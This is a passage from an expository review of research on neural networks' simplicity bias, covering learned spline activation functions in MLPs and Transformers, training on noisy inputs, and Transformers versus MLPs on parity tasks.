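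Tabular data allow the most direct comparison with the results of Goldblum and colleagues. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary MLPs generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. MLPs with learned activation functions did as well as the trees. The best networks had low complexity on some datasets and high complexity on others. A standard network can generalise well on tables, as Goldblum and colleagues found, even if its bias is far from ideal for many of them.

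Learned activation functions also sped up training on arithmetic tasks. For addition modulo 27, networks with a learned function reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks. In a transfer test on 22 algorithmic tasks, ReLU averaged 19.9% accuracy. Functions learned on one task averaged 54.0% across all 22, and a function learned on all 22 reached 61.5%. A single bias can therefore suit a family of tasks better than ReLU's bias does.

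These experiments used small MLPs, and their results do not show that complexity alone explains the improvements. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, networks with learned activation functions and networks with ReLU differed in accuracy at the same level of complexity. The paper accepts that the simplicity bias works very well on average.

### Transformers tuned to one dataset

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, extended the method to Transformers. They replaced GELU in the MLP layers with a spline. In attention, they replaced the exponential that the softmax applies to each score with

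$$\phi'(q)^\top \phi'(k),$$

where $q$ is a query, $k$ is a key and $\phi'$ is another spline.

Training a network's activation function along with its weights gives it extra parameters, which could explain any advantage over a standard network. To avoid this problem, the researchers first trained the weights and the splines together, but adjusted the splines on a separate part of the training data. On the algorithmic tasks, eight networks with different random weights shared the same splines. The researchers then froze the splines, discarded the weights and trained a new network from scratch, with an activation function as fixed as GELU. The new network and the standard Transformer used the same settings, such as learning rate and width, which the researchers had chosen to suit the standard Transformer.

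When both stages use the same dataset, the spline still has one advantage over GELU because it already reflects that dataset. It loses this advantage in runs that take the spline from one dataset and train on another.

The algorithmic tasks included copying, adding four-digit numbers and evaluating nested arithmetic expressions. Tuned Transformers learned addition and nested arithmetic about two to three times faster than standard ones. On some tasks, the standard Transformer's results varied greatly with the random seed, and tuning largely removed this variation. On nested arithmetic, only the tuned Transformer reached perfect test accuracy, although the standard one fitted the training data. Most of the gain came from the MLP spline because the attention splines were hard to optimise.

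Few of these gains transferred. Ordinary addition and addition with reversed digits shared some benefit, but many splines did worse than GELU on other tasks. This differs from the earlier transfer result, probably because the 22 earlier tasks were all operations on two numbers, while these ranged from arithmetic to balanced parentheses. The researchers measured transfer after a fixed number of training steps, so a low score may mean slow learning rather than an inability to learn the task.

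The gains were much smaller for language. On TinyStories, a two-layer model predicted 59.9% of tokens correctly with linear MLP layers, 63.7% with GELU and 64.3% with the best spline. On computer code, the splines' gain over GELU was somewhat larger relative to GELU's gain over linear layers. Splines tuned on one language or code dataset worked about equally well on the others.

The researchers also tuned a spline on a two-layer model and reused it in larger models trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The table shows the validation loss, where lower is better:

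| Layers | Parameters | Linear MLP layers | ReLU | GELU | Learned spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 million | 4.21 | 4.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 105 million | 4.05 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| 8 | 133 million | 3.94 | 3.78 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 148 million | 3.91 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| 12 | 162 million | 3.89 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

At 12 layers, the spline's 0.04 advantage in loss means about 4% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Each figure averages only three runs, and GELU's loss was 0.03 higher with ten layers than with eight, so differences of this size may partly be noise.

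Teney, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the standard Transformer is rarely a local optimum, meaning that small changes to its design can improve it. This holds for GELU in most of their experiments, but not for the softmax. When attention started as an exact softmax, the search barely changed it.

### Training on noisy inputs

A simplicity bias should help when the training data contain errors, because fitting every error requires a complicated function. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Trapped by simplicity* that the bias can also do harm. They flipped each input bit with probability $p$ during training, kept the labels of the original inputs, and tested the networks on inputs without noise.

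If the true function is the AND of two bits and each bit is flipped with probability $p=0.3$, a noisy input of 11 was originally 11 with probability $0.7^2=0.49$. The better guess is therefore 0, as it is for the other three inputs. A constant 0 is right 75% of the time on noisy data, compared with 74.5% for AND. A learner that minimises its error on noisy data will therefore move away from the true function even without a simplicity bias.

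Peters and colleagues prove that this effect is general. For a random function of many bits, the best predictor on noisy data has an expected normalised average sensitivity of about

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\right).$$

The best predictor on noisy data has a sensitivity of 0.43 for $p=0.1$ and 0.24 for $p=0.3$, while the function itself has a sensitivity of about 0.5. But for parity, and for majority over an odd number of bits, the best predictor is the function itself. Transformers learned sparse versions of these two functions from noisy inputs more reliably than LSTMs did. On 3,200 random functions that depended on five to eight bits, transformers typically failed to find the true function, although their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible.

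Those failures alone do not show that the prior is at fault, since the true function was also the worse predictor in training. The researchers therefore designed a target function that predicts noisy data almost as well as a much less sensitive alternative. Transformers moved towards the alternative. When the training objective also rewarded high sensitivity, Transformers could learn the target, but only for a narrow range of reward strengths. (The paper's abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but its formula penalises low sensitivity.) LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training data.

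In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared Transformers with MLPs on parities of half the input bits. In the noisy version, the parity gave the wrong label for a fixed share of the training examples. Transformers were more robust to this noise, while MLPs did better on parities of more bits and improved more steadily with additional data. Paren attributes both differences to a stronger simplicity bias in Transformers.

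The noise result could also be due to how the networks were trained. Paren used weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) for the Transformers but not for the MLPs, and both methods discourage memorisation. The Transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs.

Transformers seem to struggle with large parities largely because they learn them slowly. With 18 input bits and 10,000 training steps, they reached a test accuracy of 75.7% on 8,000 examples but only 50.1% on 80,000. On the larger set, even the training accuracy was 50.6%, so the network had hardly begun to learn. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the Transformers learned the same parity perfectly from 80,000 examples. With 22 bits, however, they still fitted the training data more slowly when the dataset was larger.

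One of Paren's results is hard to explain by a bias towards low sensitivity. With 16 input bits, both architectures learned the parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs. A parity of half the bits has a normalised average sensitivity of 0.5, the same as a typical random function. A function that memorises the 8,000 labels and outputs 0 everywhere else has a sensitivity of at most about 0.12. A learner that only minimised average sensitivity would choose the memorising function. The trained networks must have favoured the parity for some other reason, perhaps because it has a short description or is easy for gradient descent to find.

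### Do Transformers succeed because of their prior?

The language experiments limit how much of the Transformer's success its activation function can explain. In 12-layer models on FineWeb, replacing linear MLP layers with GELU lowered the loss by 0.17, and replacing GELU with the learned spline lowered it by a further 0.04. On TinyStories, the learned splines resembled sine wavelets. Random sine networks compute much more complex functions than random GELU networks, so Transformers with these splines may have a quite different prior. If so, the level of complexity favoured before training matters little for language models of this size. This is an inference, because Teney, Jiang and colleagues compared learning speed and accuracy, not the complexity of the untrained networks.

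It would fit the course of training, though, since the tuned models' advantage on the language datasets was largest early on and then shrank, as expected if more data made the initial bias less important. The prior may also matter through parts of the Transformer that these experiments didn't change, such as weight sharing across positions.

On algorithmic tasks, the standard bias is clearly not the best one, so a fixed Transformer is not the ideal general learner. But a single learner could still be general if it chose its own bias, for example by trying many activation functions and keeping the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if one picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, there is a more than 99% probability that the error on new data will exceed the validation error by less than 3.4 percentage points.

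It is not yet known whether one activation function could serve both language and arithmetic. The function learned jointly on 22 algorithmic tasks was better on average than the specialised ones, but those tasks were closely related. As a next step, Teney, Jiang and colleagues suggest tuning one Transformer for several different tasks at once.
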